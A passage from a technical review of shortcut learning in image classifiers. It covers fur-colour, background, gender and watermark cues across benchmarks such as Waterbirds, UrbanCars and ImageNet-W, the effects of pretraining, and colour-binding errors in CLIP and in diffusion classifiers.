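| Dark dogs | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| Bright cats | 77.4 | 22.6 |
| Dark cats | 9.4 | 90.6 |

Colour didn't affect accuracy on dogs, but the network misclassified more than three quarters of the bright cats. A classifier that used only colour would have misclassified dark dogs as well as bright cats. The network seems to have learned that an animal is a cat only if it looks like a cat and is dark. The cluster theory doesn't predict this asymmetry, since dark dogs and bright cats are equally rare in training.

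Because of such mixtures, the researchers based their "shortcut label" on the network's test answers instead of on fur colour itself. It labels dark cats as cats and everything else as dogs. This label agrees with the true one on 97.5% of the training images. It also agrees well with the network's answers, but only because the researchers designed it to match them.

Availability is the more informative measurement, and Lim and colleagues propose a version that works on real photographs. It measures how closely a labelling of the images lines up with the kernel's fast patterns, estimated from 500 training images. In a ResNet-18 that started from random weights, the shortcut label was more available than the true label early and late in training, and the network's answers followed the shortcut label. In one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label was more available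 throughout, and the answers mostly followed it. The researchers show these results only as graphs. Their text doesn't make clear which kind of network produced the table above, though the failure on bright cats looks more like a result of random starting weights.

### Wide margins are not the only cause

Another explanation is that training with the usual cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the *margin* even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The margin is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training images. A boundary that uses colour as well as species can have a wider margin, so training could keep the network relying on colour. Puli and colleagues, whom Lim and colleagues cite, regard this as a main cause.

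Lim and colleagues examine a remedy that should remove the pressure towards wide margins. It discourages large outputs by adding a penalty of (λ/2)·f(x)² to the loss, where f(x) is the network's output and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that as λ grows without limit, the ratios between a linear network's final weights approach those from training with squared error. The table of clusters gives these ratios, and the large cluster dominates in them, so the shortcut can survive without any reward for wide margins.

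Their experiments are consistent with the argument. On two-class coloured digits, networks scored about 92% whether trained with cross-entropy, squared error or the penalty, while a network trained on the original digits scored more than 98%. The argument doesn't show that margins are unimportant. It also applies to an infinitely strong penalty, whereas the experiments on images used a strength of 0.1. Lim and colleagues describe the availability test on the cats and dogs only with cross-entropy.

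### What a proof for linear networks covers

A linear network multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It can detect that a picture is mostly dark, but it cannot recognise an ear that may appear anywhere in the frame at any angle. Such a model can hardly use species as a cue unless cats and dogs differ in their average image. The proof shows how unequal groups favour one cue over another when the network can use both, but it leaves out what makes species hard to learn.

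The formula for learning speed also assumes an infinitely wide network. The formula for the final weights doesn't, because it describes the best linear function whatever route training takes. Both formulas assume that images scatter equally in every direction around their cluster's average, which isn't true of photographs.

The calculation for 95% and 5% clusters also assumes that the average images have equal length. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that when the lengths differ, the eigenvalue and the final weight can indicate different clusters, so the feature learned fastest may not be the most influential.

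The evidence from ordinary networks is weaker for photographs than for digits. On coloured digits, the shortcut label was more available than the true label by 0.098, with a standard deviation of 0.013 over five runs. On a set of bird photographs, the difference was 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.045. In a variant with smaller birds, a ResNet-18 eventually followed the shortcut label, although that label had been less available than the true one throughout training. Lim and colleagues suspect that the network had first learned to give the most common answer to every picture, and that this acted as another shortcut.

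## Backgrounds, gender and watermarks as the misleading cue

Fur colour is a property of the animal, but a misleading cue can also be the scenery behind an object, a trait such as gender that shows in many parts of a picture, or a mark printed over the picture. Researchers have built tests for all of these.

### Birds on land and water

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by placing birds from one photo collection on landscapes from another. The label is "waterbird" or "landbird", and the misleading cue is the background, which is either water or land. According to Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. Another 1,199 images are for validation and 5,794 are for testing.

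Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training images. If these are 5% of the waterbirds, the set contains about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, so waterbirds on land are rare both among waterbirds and among birds on land.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group a network classifies worst. After ordinary training, a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, but 60.0% on the worst group. This failure has little effect on the average because the affected groups are small. If the worst group was the waterbirds on land, about 1.2% of the images, getting 40% of them wrong would lower the average by only half a point.

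Worst-group accuracy also detects reversed rules, which conflict accuracy misses. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on its worst group, and so would one that had learned the opposite rule, even though it would score 100% on conflicting images. The SelecMix network with the reversed colour rule got 29.03% of the aligned cats and dogs right, so its worst-group accuracy could be no higher than that. However, the measure requires a cue label for every test image, and it is noisier than an average over the whole test set because it depends on a single group.

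Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss, instead of the average over all images. The method requires a group label for every training image. A large network can classify every training image in all four groups correctly, which leaves group DRO little to improve, so they also tried to prevent memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

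| | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Stopping early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Ordinary training did far worse on the rare groups when it was stopped early. This fits the assumption behind Learning from Failure that a network learns the misleading cue first and the exceptions later. Group DRO benefited from the same restrictions, because it could no longer reach a low loss on the rare groups by memorising them.

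Newer methods have nearly closed the gap without group labels. Ciranni and colleagues trained an image generator on the biased photographs and used its output to train a deliberately biased network, which couldn't memorise the real exceptions because it never saw them. They then used the network's errors to choose which real images to emphasise. One version of the method scored 91.56% on the worst group, compared with 91.40% for group DRO with labels. But Waterbirds may be an easy benchmark. Lynch and colleagues point to earlier work in which balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty, which makes sense if waterbirds are as rare in the training set as estimated above.

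### Faces sorted by age and gender

BFFHQ comes from a collection of 70,000 portraits. The target is age and the misleading cue is gender. In the training set, nearly all the "young" people (aged 10 to 29) are women and nearly all the "old" people (aged 40 to 59) are men. Leaving out people in their thirties probably makes age easier to learn, much as leaving out spotted and striped animals made fur colour easier to learn.

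The original version has 19,200 training images, of which 96, or 0.5%, are exceptions. *BiaSwap* (2021), which introduced the dataset, describes a test set of 2,000 images with age and gender evenly distributed, while Ciranni and colleagues count 1,000. Lee and colleagues, who developed BiasEnsemble, removed the aligned images from their test set, so their scores cannot be compared with scores from an evenly distributed set.

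Seo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on the faces and the birds, using ordinary training under the same conditions as for the cats and dogs. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on conflicting images, then on aligned images, for checkpoints chosen using validation images.

| Conflict ratio | Faces (cue: gender) | Birds (cue: background) | Cats and dogs (cue: fur) |
|---|---|---|---|
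| 0% | 37.96 / 99.32 | 21.74 / 95.09 | 20.03 / 97.32 |
| 1% | 54.54 / 99.16 | 27.73 / 95.14 | 27.28 / 96.75 |
| 5% | 76.88 / 99.16 | 46.00 / 94.05 | 56.55 / 96.00 |

At a conflict ratio of 0%, backgrounds misled the network about as much as fur did, and gender misled it less. The gap between aligned and conflict accuracy was 73 points for backgrounds in the bird images, 77 for fur in the pet images and 61 for gender in the face images. This gap roughly indicates how much a network relies on the cue.

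Accuracy on the faces also recovered fastest as exceptions were added, perhaps partly because the face dataset is larger. At a ratio of 1%, there are 192 exceptions among the faces and 80 among the cats and dogs. On conflicting faces, Lee and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55.64% with 96 exceptions, 60.96% with 192, 69.00% with 384 and 82.88% with 960.

The bird scores also illustrate the benefit of pretraining. With 5% exceptions, the pretrained network of Sagawa and colleagues scored at least 60.0% on every group, and so on the conflicting images, where the network that started from random weights scored 46.00%. The two networks also differed in size and training settings.

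### A cue with many parts

Fur brightness is close to a single quantity, but gender shows in hair, make-up, beards and clothes, and a network can use some of these without the others. When Seo and colleagues searched the training images for keywords that predict age, the top three were "woman", "hair" and "dress" for the young and "man", "suit" and "tie" for the old, in that order.

Lee and colleagues trained five deliberately biased networks on the faces, varying only the random starting weights. They used heatmaps to find the areas each network relied on most, then measured how much of each facial feature those areas covered. One network's areas covered 98% of the lips but only 4% of the hair, while another's covered 74% of the eyebrows and 18% of the lips. A heatmap shows where a network responds but not what it responds to, so the networks may have used some of these areas to judge age.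 Still, the networks clearly had not all learned the same cue.

This makes a conflict score harder to interpret. A young man with long hair counts as conflicting because he is a man, but a network that had learned "long hair means young" would classify him correctly. The 37.96% accuracy on conflicting faces at a ratio of 0% may therefore include correct answers that came from a shortcut. This problem is less likely with fur colour, especially in a dataset without patterned animals.

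A cue with many parts also makes exceptions harder to find. BiasEnsemble's filter, which is meant to remove exceptions, kept 24% of them among the faces, compared with 9.5% among the cats and dogs and 1.4% among the coloured digits. Removing the cue from a network's features was also hard. Kim and colleagues' method for doing so beat ordinary training by less than two points at all four conflict ratios in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

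Some debiasing methods taught networks the reversed rule on birds as well as on cats and dogs, but not on faces. At a conflict ratio of 0%, with checkpoints selected using conflicting test images, SelecMix scored 83.71% on conflicting birds and 27.94% on aligned ones. On faces, it scored 57.48% on conflicting images and 62.68% on aligned ones. A rule may be harder to reverse when the cue has no single opposite, but no experiment has tested this.

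Gender can mislead a network in web images too. Seo and colleagues used pictures from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, to train a network to tell doctors from nurses. Their search identified "male" as the cue for doctors and "female" as the cue for nurses. With ordinary training, the network scored 43.98% on images that conflicted with these cues and 92.42% on images that matched them. Adding edited pictures changed the scores to 53.08% and 88.34%, a gain of only 2.5 points on average.

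### Generated dogs in six places

Lynch and colleagues made Spawrious with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It has 152,064 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. The prompts also varied the pose, the time of day and the fur colour (black, brown, white or unspecified). Fur colour therefore shouldn't predict the breed, as long as the generator followed the prompts.

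Spawrious has two kinds of misleading pattern. In the *one-to-one* kind, each breed usually appears against its own background. In the *many-to-many* kind, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. The table shows the hardest version of each.

| Breed | One-to-one, training | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, training | Many-to-many, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle, some beach | mountain | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
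| Dachshund | mountain, some beach | snow | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Labrador | snow, some beach | desert | desert, mountain | beach, snow |
| Corgi | desert, some beach | jungle | desert, mountain | beach, snow |

Each breed appears against its own background in 97% of the images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds show a beach. Because the beach doesn't suggest any particular breed, these images are not bias-conflicting in the usual sense. No training image shows a bulldog in the mountains, so none directly contradicts the rule "mountain means dachshund".

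In the many-to-many design, the background narrows the answer from four equally common breeds to two, so a classifier that used only the background would be right on half the training images. To do better, a network has to learn something about dogs, but it can still use the background to choose the pair. If it then tells the two breeds within each pair apart perfectly, it will score 100% in training and 0% in testing, even though it has learned some real features of dogs.

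The networks started from ImageNet weights and scored 98 to 99% on new images with the training backgrounds. The table gives their percentage accuracy with changed backgrounds. The last column gives the highest score among five methods designed to make networks less sensitive to such changes.

| Version | Ordinary training, ResNet-18 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | Best other method, ResNet-50 |
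|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.15 | 77.49 | 89.66 |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.85 | 76.60 | 81.05 |
| One-to-one, hard | 65.65 | 71.32 | 80.40 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.51 | 83.80 | 85.76 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 51.36 | 53.05 | 67.82 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47.02 | 58.70 | 68.93 |

All these scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the networks had learned a good deal about the breeds, but their errors still followed the backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one version, the most common mistake was labelling dachshunds, which appear on snow in the test set, as labradors, which had appeared on snow in training.

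ResNet-50 did better on the easy many-to-many version than on any one-to-one version, so the many-to-many pattern is not always harder. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well ordinary training did, and give no theoretical reason for the differences between them. The best method also varied across the six versions, with three different methods each performing best on at least one.

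### Cats on sofas and dogs on bikes

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) groups photographs of cats and dogs by their surroundings, without editing the images. It uses photographs from Visual Genome that are tagged with the objects they contain, and makes a set for every combination of class and tag, such as "cat with sink". It contains 12,868 sets across 410 classes.

They also measured how far apart two sets are. The overlap of two sets is the number of images they share, divided by the size of the smaller set. If 40 of the 50 "cat with faucet" pictures also show a sink, the overlap with a larger "cat with sink" set is 0.8. Linking the sets that overlap forms a network, in which each set gets a position based on its links. The distance between two sets' positions measures how much their surroundings differ, even if they share no images.

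In the cats and dogs experiment, the training cats are on sofas and beds, and the test images show dogs with shelves. Liang and Zou kept the training cats and test images fixed and trained on four different sets of dogs, always with 400 training images in total. As the distance between the training and test dogs rose from 0.44 to 0.71, 1.12 and 1.43, the score for ordinary training fell from 84.4% to 60.5%, 35.7% and 24.0%. Of the five methods they compared, ordinary training was best at the smallest distance and worst at the two largest.

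Liang and Zou describe a test set of 129 images, all of dogs. At the largest distance, the network therefore labelled about three quarters of the dogs as cats, probably because a room with shelves looks more like the cats' surroundings than the training dogs'. The test doesn't measure whether the network could still recognise a cat. With so few images, a score near 24% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the best method's 10-point lead at that distance is only moderately strong evidence that it is better.

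*HSFM* (2026) describes a version of MetaShift that trains on 611 cats on sofas or beds and 512 dogs with benches or bikes, then tests on 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves. The surroundings predict the label perfectly in training, as fur colour does in TB1. But a model trained on TB1 is tested on dark dogs and bright cats, which contradict the colour rule, whereas the shelves in MetaShift don't appear in training at all. Lynch and colleagues similarly object that MetaShift doesn't create an explicit misleading correlation. It is better understood as a test of unfamiliar surroundings than of one known shortcut.

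### Two cues at once

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars to test networks with two misleading cues, the background and a second object. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who derived the information bound.) The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a cut-out car pasted in the centre of a landscape, such as an alley or a forest road, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, on the right.

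Each cue matches the car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains all combinations equally often.

Li and colleagues report how far accuracy drops when a cue stops matching the class. The table converts these drops into accuracy percentages. Its first column gives the average accuracy, weighted by the training mix.

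| Training | Training mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2 | 85.6 | 78.8 | 34.0 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

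A network given ordinary training lost 15 points when the background was misleading, 11 when the object was misleading, and 69 when both were. One correct cue was usually enough for the network to answer correctly, so a test that changes one cue at a time underestimates how much the network depends on the two together.

Suppressing one cue often strengthened the other. Group DRO with background labels cut the background drop from about 15 points to 4, but the object drop grew from 11 to 27. With object labels, the object drop shrank and the background drop rose to 31. The likely reason is that, with background labels, the method gives more weight to cars on the wrong background, and the object still matches the car in 95% of those images. In the most extreme case, discarding images until the groups defined by object labels were the same size gave a background drop of 60 points, almost four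 times that of ordinary training.

Methods that infer the misleading cue from a network's early mistakes have a related problem, because the network learns the cues at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers on balanced images matched the background cue 82.6% of the time and the object cue 60.6%. After the second pass, both were at roughly 71%. JTT trains a first network briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the images that the first got wrong. When the first network trained for one pass, the second relied less on the background and more on the object than an ordinarily trained network did, but when the first trained for two passes, the second relied more on the background and less on the object.

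Some methods avoid the trade-off. Two general-purpose training techniques reduced both drops somewhat, and Last Layer Ensemble, which Li and colleagues propose, reduced them far more. It makes altered training images by swapping backgrounds and objects between the classes, and trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration. Another small classifier sets the weight of each final layer. The method needs no labels for individual images, but a developer has to know the cues in advance.

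Seo and colleagues trained models to detect smiling in photographs of celebrities, using a training set in which smiling was correlated with two cues, being female and being young. Ordinary training reached 96.62% accuracy on images with the same mix as the training set, but 46.90% on the worst group. BiasEdit, which edited both cues, raised accuracy on the worst group to 63.41% and lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

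### The watermark on the cartons

Li and colleagues also found a cue in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images.

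ImageNet-W tests for the watermark cue by adding a transparent Chinese watermark to every ImageNet validation image. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across all the models tested was 10.7 points. On cartons, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 40 points.

The average probability that the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by 7.56 points, which is more specific evidence than the 26.7-point drop in accuracy that the network associated the watermark with cartons. The rise was much smaller than the drop, so many of the new errors were probably other wrong answers. A watermark also covers part of the object and adds something that looks like text, which could confuse even a network that had never learned to associate it with cartons.

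On ImageNet, reducing a model's reliance on one cue also seemed to increase its reliance on others, but the evidence is weaker than for UrbanCars. When Li and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a ResNet-50, the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 30 points, and by 36 points when they also varied the texture of the training images. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three photographs. Many of the other increases that they count as greater reliance on a shortcut are also only a few percent of the original drop in accuracy, and their tables don't show the variation between runs.

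### What one planted colour can miss

Results on UrbanCars show how a test with one planted cue could be misleading. If a researcher tested the networks only on unusual backgrounds and left the object matching the car 95% of the time, ordinary training would score about 80% and group DRO with background labels about 89%. Group DRO would look like a success, although accuracy on cars with an unusual object had fallen from 86% to 69%.

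The cats and dogs benchmark could have the same problem. As the keyword search showed, leashes and grass also help to predict "dog" in the training photographs. A dark dog on a leash breaks the colour pattern but still fits the leash pattern, so if a debiasing method made a network rely less on fur colour and more on leashes and lawns, its accuracy on dark dogs would rise even if it were no better at recognising dogs. The published results for these photographs break accuracy down by fur colour but not by surroundings, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is probably smaller than in UrbanCars, where the second cue matches the class 95% of the time by design. The networks that Penzel and Denzler tested hardly responded to a darker background, but darkening a background does not change the kind of place it shows.

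Some remedies for colour bias may also reduce background bias. Changing a dog's fur from light to dark means colour no longer predicts "dog", but the dog is still on the same lawn, so grass still does. Turning the dog into a cat puts a cat on the lawn, which weakens both cues. BiasEdit uses both kinds of edit, and this difference between them may be one reason they worked better together on the cats and dogs than either did alone.

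A fairer test would also sort the test images by a second cue, giving eight groups instead of four. Some groups would be small because photographers rarely take certain kinds of picture.

### Pasting, selecting and generating

Pasting cut-out objects onto backgrounds, such as birds onto landscapes, can produce any combination in any proportion, including those that are rare in ordinary photographs. But the pictures are artificial. A cut-out keeps its pose and lighting, so a bird photographed while swimming may end up on a forest floor. In UrbanCars the extra object is always to the right of the car, which may make it easier for a network to use than a cow that could be anywhere in the scene.

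Selected photographs look natural, but selecting for one cue also selects whatever appears with it. Choosing men also selects suits and ties, and choosing cats on sofas also selects living rooms. In MetaShift one picture can belong to several sets, so Liang and Zou had to remove training images that also appeared in the test set. Selection also discards a lot of data. BFFHQ's training set uses about 27% of the portraits in the original collection.

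Researchers can generate a nearly unlimited number of pictures and vary every property they name in the prompt. The generator determines the rest, and it may associate certain breeds with certain places. It can also produce pictures that don't match the prompt. Lynch and colleagues sometimes got pictures without a dog, so they captioned every image with another model and kept only those whose captions contained the important keywords. A caption that mentions a dog doesn't guarantee that the dog is the requested breed.

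Seo and colleagues compared generating new training images with editing existing ones. On the faces, images generated from captions lowered the average of aligned and conflict accuracy from 68.64% to 62.02%, while edited photographs raised it to 80.70%. On the birds, generated images raised the average from 58.42% to 62.02%, and edited ones raised it to 74.88%. They also asked 22 people to rate 80 edited web images on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.3 for how well the edits preserved the rest of the image and 4.1 for how correctly they made the intended change.

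## Pretrained models and colour cues

Many of the networks in the cats and dogs experiments started from random weights, so they could learn about dogs only from the biased photographs. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to tell apart many breeds in many colours. Developers often start from pretrained weights, so the practical importance of the benchmark depends partly on whether pretrained networks still learn the colour shortcut.

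### The same animals from different starting weights

Kim and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-18 only on bright dogs and dark cats, and it correctly classified 74.98% of dark dogs and bright cats. Seo and colleagues' ResNet-18, which started from random weights and had the same kind of training set, classified 20.03% correctly. Pretraining probably doesn't explain the whole 55-point gap, because the two studies also used different images and settings. The experiment by Lee and colleagues, who introduced the random layer, falls between these two.

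| | Kim and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | ImageNet | random | random |
| Training images | 10,047 | 10,047 | probably about 6,400 |
| Accuracy on reversed colours (%) | 74.98 | 40.3 | 20.03 |
| Accuracy on the usual colours (%) | about 99 (estimate) | 95.0 (training images) | 97.32 |
| Gap between the two (points) | about 24 | about 55 | 77 |

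The first two columns give the closest comparison. Both groups trained the same type of network on the same bright dogs and dark cats, and took their test animals from the same collection of dark dogs and bright cats. Lee and colleagues' network scored about 35 points lower, even though they chose its learning rate and batch size using animals with the colours reversed, which should have helped it.

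Some of those 35 points may still come from the training settings. The two networks that started from random weights differ by 20 points, or by 14 if Seo and colleagues also choose their checkpoint on reversed animals, and pretraining can't explain that gap. Seo and colleagues had fewer training images, since they set aside a fifth for validation, and they randomly cropped and flipped the images. If such choices can move the score by 14 points or more, the 35-point difference is only a rough estimate of what pretraining contributes.

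Pretraining did not remove the shortcut. Under the simple model used earlier, a 24-point gap means that colour determined about a quarter of the pretrained network's answers, compared with about three quarters in the experiment by Seo and colleagues.

A clean comparison would train the same type of network on the same images from both random and pretrained weights, several times each. Researchers would have to tune the settings separately for each starting point, because a learning rate that suits random weights can destroy what a pretrained network has learned. They would also need to use one rule for choosing checkpoints and report accuracy on both the usual and the reversed colours.

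It would also help to include a network pretrained on ImageNet without its cats and dogs. If that network did as well as one pretrained on all of ImageNet, the benefit would come from a general ability to recognise shapes and parts. If it did much worse, the benefit would come from having already seen cats and dogs in many colours. In that case, a developer whose categories are missing from ImageNet could expect less protection.

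### Grey hair in an age classifier

Results from Penzel and Denzler seem to suggest the opposite. They trained eight types of network to tell young people from old in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, each once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. Grey hair is rarer among the people labelled young, so an accurate classifier should learn to use it.

They then took a photograph of one young person and used an image editor to turn the hair grey-white in small steps. They tested each network on this series before training and after each of the 100 passes through the data, for a total of 101 tests per network. As with fur colour, the score is the average change in the network's output per step. The table gives the average score over all the tests and the number of tests in which the network's answer changed as the hair turned grey.

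| Network | Accuracy, pretrained (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Hair score, pretrained | Hair score, random | Answer changed, pretrained | Answer changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.37 | 84.38 | 0.0201 | 0.0038 | 55 | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.75 | 84.20 | 0.0319 | 0.0033 | 86 | 5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 85.98 | 83.63 | 0.0180 | 0.0024 | 42 | 1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.61 | 84.14 | 0.0115 | 0.0034 | 26 | 3 |
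| MobileNetV3-L | 85.94 | 83.05 | 0.0138 | 0.0021 | 26 | 1 |
| ConvMixer | 86.08 | 81.49 | 0.0145 | 0.0114 | 32 | 49 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.51 | 72.49 | 0.0178 | 0.0085 | 54 | 55 |
| Swin-S | 85.72 | 50.25 | 0.0227 | 0.00001 | 67 | 0 |

The pretrained version had the higher score for every type of network. For ResNet-18 the score was about five times as high, although the two versions differed by only one point in accuracy. The pattern is weaker for ConvMixer and ViT, where the version trained from random weights changed its answer at least as often as the pretrained one. Swin-S learned nothing when trained from random weights, so that version's score of almost zero is not evidence about hair.

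These results are compatible with those for the cats and dogs. Grey hair is a real but imperfect sign of age, so a network that uses it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Grey hair is also harder to extract than bright fur. Bright fur can change the average of a whole picture, which a network can detect almost from the start. To use grey hair, a network has to find the hair and distinguish it from a pale wall, which is easier if it already recognises objects. Pretraining may therefore make both the intended feature and the subtler cues easier to use. On the pets, it mostly helped with the species, because the colour was already easy to detect.

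However, this evidence comes from one photograph. When Penzel and Denzler repeated the test with another young person, the scores were very small for almost every network, regardless of its starting weights. The second person wore visible make-up, which is also associated with the "young" label in CelebA, and they suspect that it influenced the networks more than the hair did.

The DenseNets classified the unedited photograph correctly after every training pass, but their response to grey hair rose and fell sharply from one pass to the next, especially in the pretrained version. Testing a single checkpoint could therefore have shown a strong dependence on hair colour or almost none.

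### Coloured patches beside moles

Penzel and Denzler also tested whether pretrained networks pick up a colour shortcut from medical data when learning to distinguish harmless moles from melanoma, a skin cancer. In one study of children's skin, doctors had placed large coloured patches next to harmless moles, and those photographs ended up in a public archive. Penzel and Denzler built a biased training set in which half of the harmless moles came from these photographs, and an unbiased one without patches.

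If the two classes are the same size, a rule that labels every picture with a patch harmless and every other picture melanoma would be right on 75% of the biased set. A network needs to learn something about moles to do better, but relying on a patch when one is present never causes an error in training.

The researchers trained four types of network, starting from ImageNet weights, on one set or the other. They then took ten melanoma photographs that the networks classified correctly and gradually blended coloured patches into them, using five different patches for each. The table shows how strongly the output responded, measured by the same score as before.

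| Network | Trained without patches | Trained with patches | ImageNet weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 | 0.00062 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 | 0.00066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 | 0.00081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 | 0.00129 |

Networks trained with patches responded at least eight times as strongly to the patch as those trained without them. On average, the three convolutional networks switched from "melanoma" to "harmless" when the patch appeared, but the ViT did not. ImageNet weights therefore didn't stop the networks from learning the shortcut, but the experiment can't show whether pretraining weakened it, because none of the networks started from random weights.

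The effect looked milder when measured by ordinary accuracy. Networks trained on images with patches scored between 4 and 8 points lower on a test set without patches than on one with them. Neither test set was designed to include the dangerous case, a melanoma next to a patch, so only the edited pictures tested it.

### Models that match pictures to text

All these networks choose from a fixed list of labels, and a researcher can introduce a cue by selecting their training images. CLIP and similar models instead combine one network for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures from the web so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called *embeddings*. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a description for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. This is called *zero-shot* classification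 because it requires no training on the categories themselves. Any colour cue must therefore come from the web pictures and their captions.

An image generator can classify pictures too. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures with the help of a written description. A *diffusion classifier* adds noise to the photograph, asks the model to predict that noise under each candidate description, and chooses the description that gives the smallest error:

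chosen description = the c that minimises the average of w(t) · ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise added, ε̂ is the model's prediction of that noise, z is the noisy picture, t is the amount of noise, and w(t) is a weight that depends on t. The idea is that a picture of a dog is easier to restore when the model is given the word "dog" than when it is given the word "cat".

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared a diffusion classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Both use the same text network, so differences between them should come from how they handle the image and compare it with the text.

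### How one object's colour ends up on another

In the colour test, the model receives a picture of two fruits or vegetables and has to choose the colour of one of them. If the picture shows a strawberry and a banana, the right description is "a red strawberry and another object". A model that tends to mix up the two will choose "a yellow strawberry and another object".

This mistake seems odd, since nearly every strawberry in the training pictures was red. Fathi and colleagues follow earlier work by Tang and colleagues, who explain it by treating the model as matching an unordered collection of concepts. The word "strawberry" already accounts for the red in the picture but not the yellow, so a description that includes "yellow" covers more of what the picture contains. The model's knowledge of typical colours therefore leads it to the wrong answer.

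Tang and colleagues measure the tendency with a score called concept association bias:

CAB = (share of answers with the other object's colour − share with the right colour + 1) / 2

A score of 1 means the model always picks the other object's colour, and 0 means it always picks the right one. A model that recognises both colours but can't tell which object has which would give each answer half the time and score 0.5.

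The researchers also used pictures with unnatural colours, such as purple bananas, which they generated with DALL-E 3. The first three columns of figures are percentages.

| Colours | Model | One object, right colour | Two objects, right colour | Two objects, other object's colour | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | OpenCLIP | 95.8 | 11.2 | 86.7 | 0.88 |
| Natural | Diffusion classifier | 77.6 | 21.2 | 64.0 | 0.71 |
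| Unnatural | OpenCLIP | 100 | 61.9 | 36.1 | 0.37 |
| Unnatural | Diffusion classifier | 100 | 61.5 | 33.9 | 0.36 |

OpenCLIP nearly always recognised the colour of a single object, but when shown two objects in their natural colours, it gave the other object's colour 86.7% of the time. The diffusion classifier did worse than OpenCLIP on single objects and better on pairs, though it still chose the other object's colour three times as often as the correct one.

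With unnatural colours, the preference for the other object's colour disappeared in both models. This fits the explanation, because the word "banana" doesn't imply purple. The description has to mention purple to describe the banana fully, and the usual colour no longer leads the model to the wrong answer.

Fathi and colleagues looked for the mechanism by checking which parts of a picture the diffusion model would change to fit a description. When the question was about the carrot's colour in a picture of an orange carrot and a purple aubergine, the largest errors were on the aubergine. When they swapped the colours, the errors moved to the carrot.

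Although the effect nearly disappeared, both models still gave the other object's colour about a third of the time, not far from the half expected if they chose between the two colours at random. The researchers also mapped which part of the picture the model linked to the word "carrot", and the result may explain these errors. With the description "a purple carrot", the model linked the word to whatever was purple, in both natural and unnatural pictures.

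The two sets of pictures also differ in more than colour. One follows the fruit pictures of earlier work, and DALL-E 3 generated the other. Both models recognised the colour of every single object in the generated set, so clearer pictures may have produced part of the improvement. Recolouring the same pictures would be a stricter test.

Fathi and colleagues ran similar tests on five other attributes, including material, shape and size. The diffusion classifier had a lower CAB than OpenCLIP in all five. They write that it was also more accurate on pairs in every category, but their figures for material contradict this. The diffusion classifier scored 7.9% and OpenCLIP scored 25.9%. The diffusion classifier's CAB for material was lower partly because it chose other wrong answers. It also lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP when the researchers changed the backgrounds of objects.

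These tests measured whether a model could identify the colour of a named object. The scores don't predict whether CLIP would call a black dog a cat, because the cats and dogs benchmark requires a model to identify the animal.

### Backgrounds inside the embeddings

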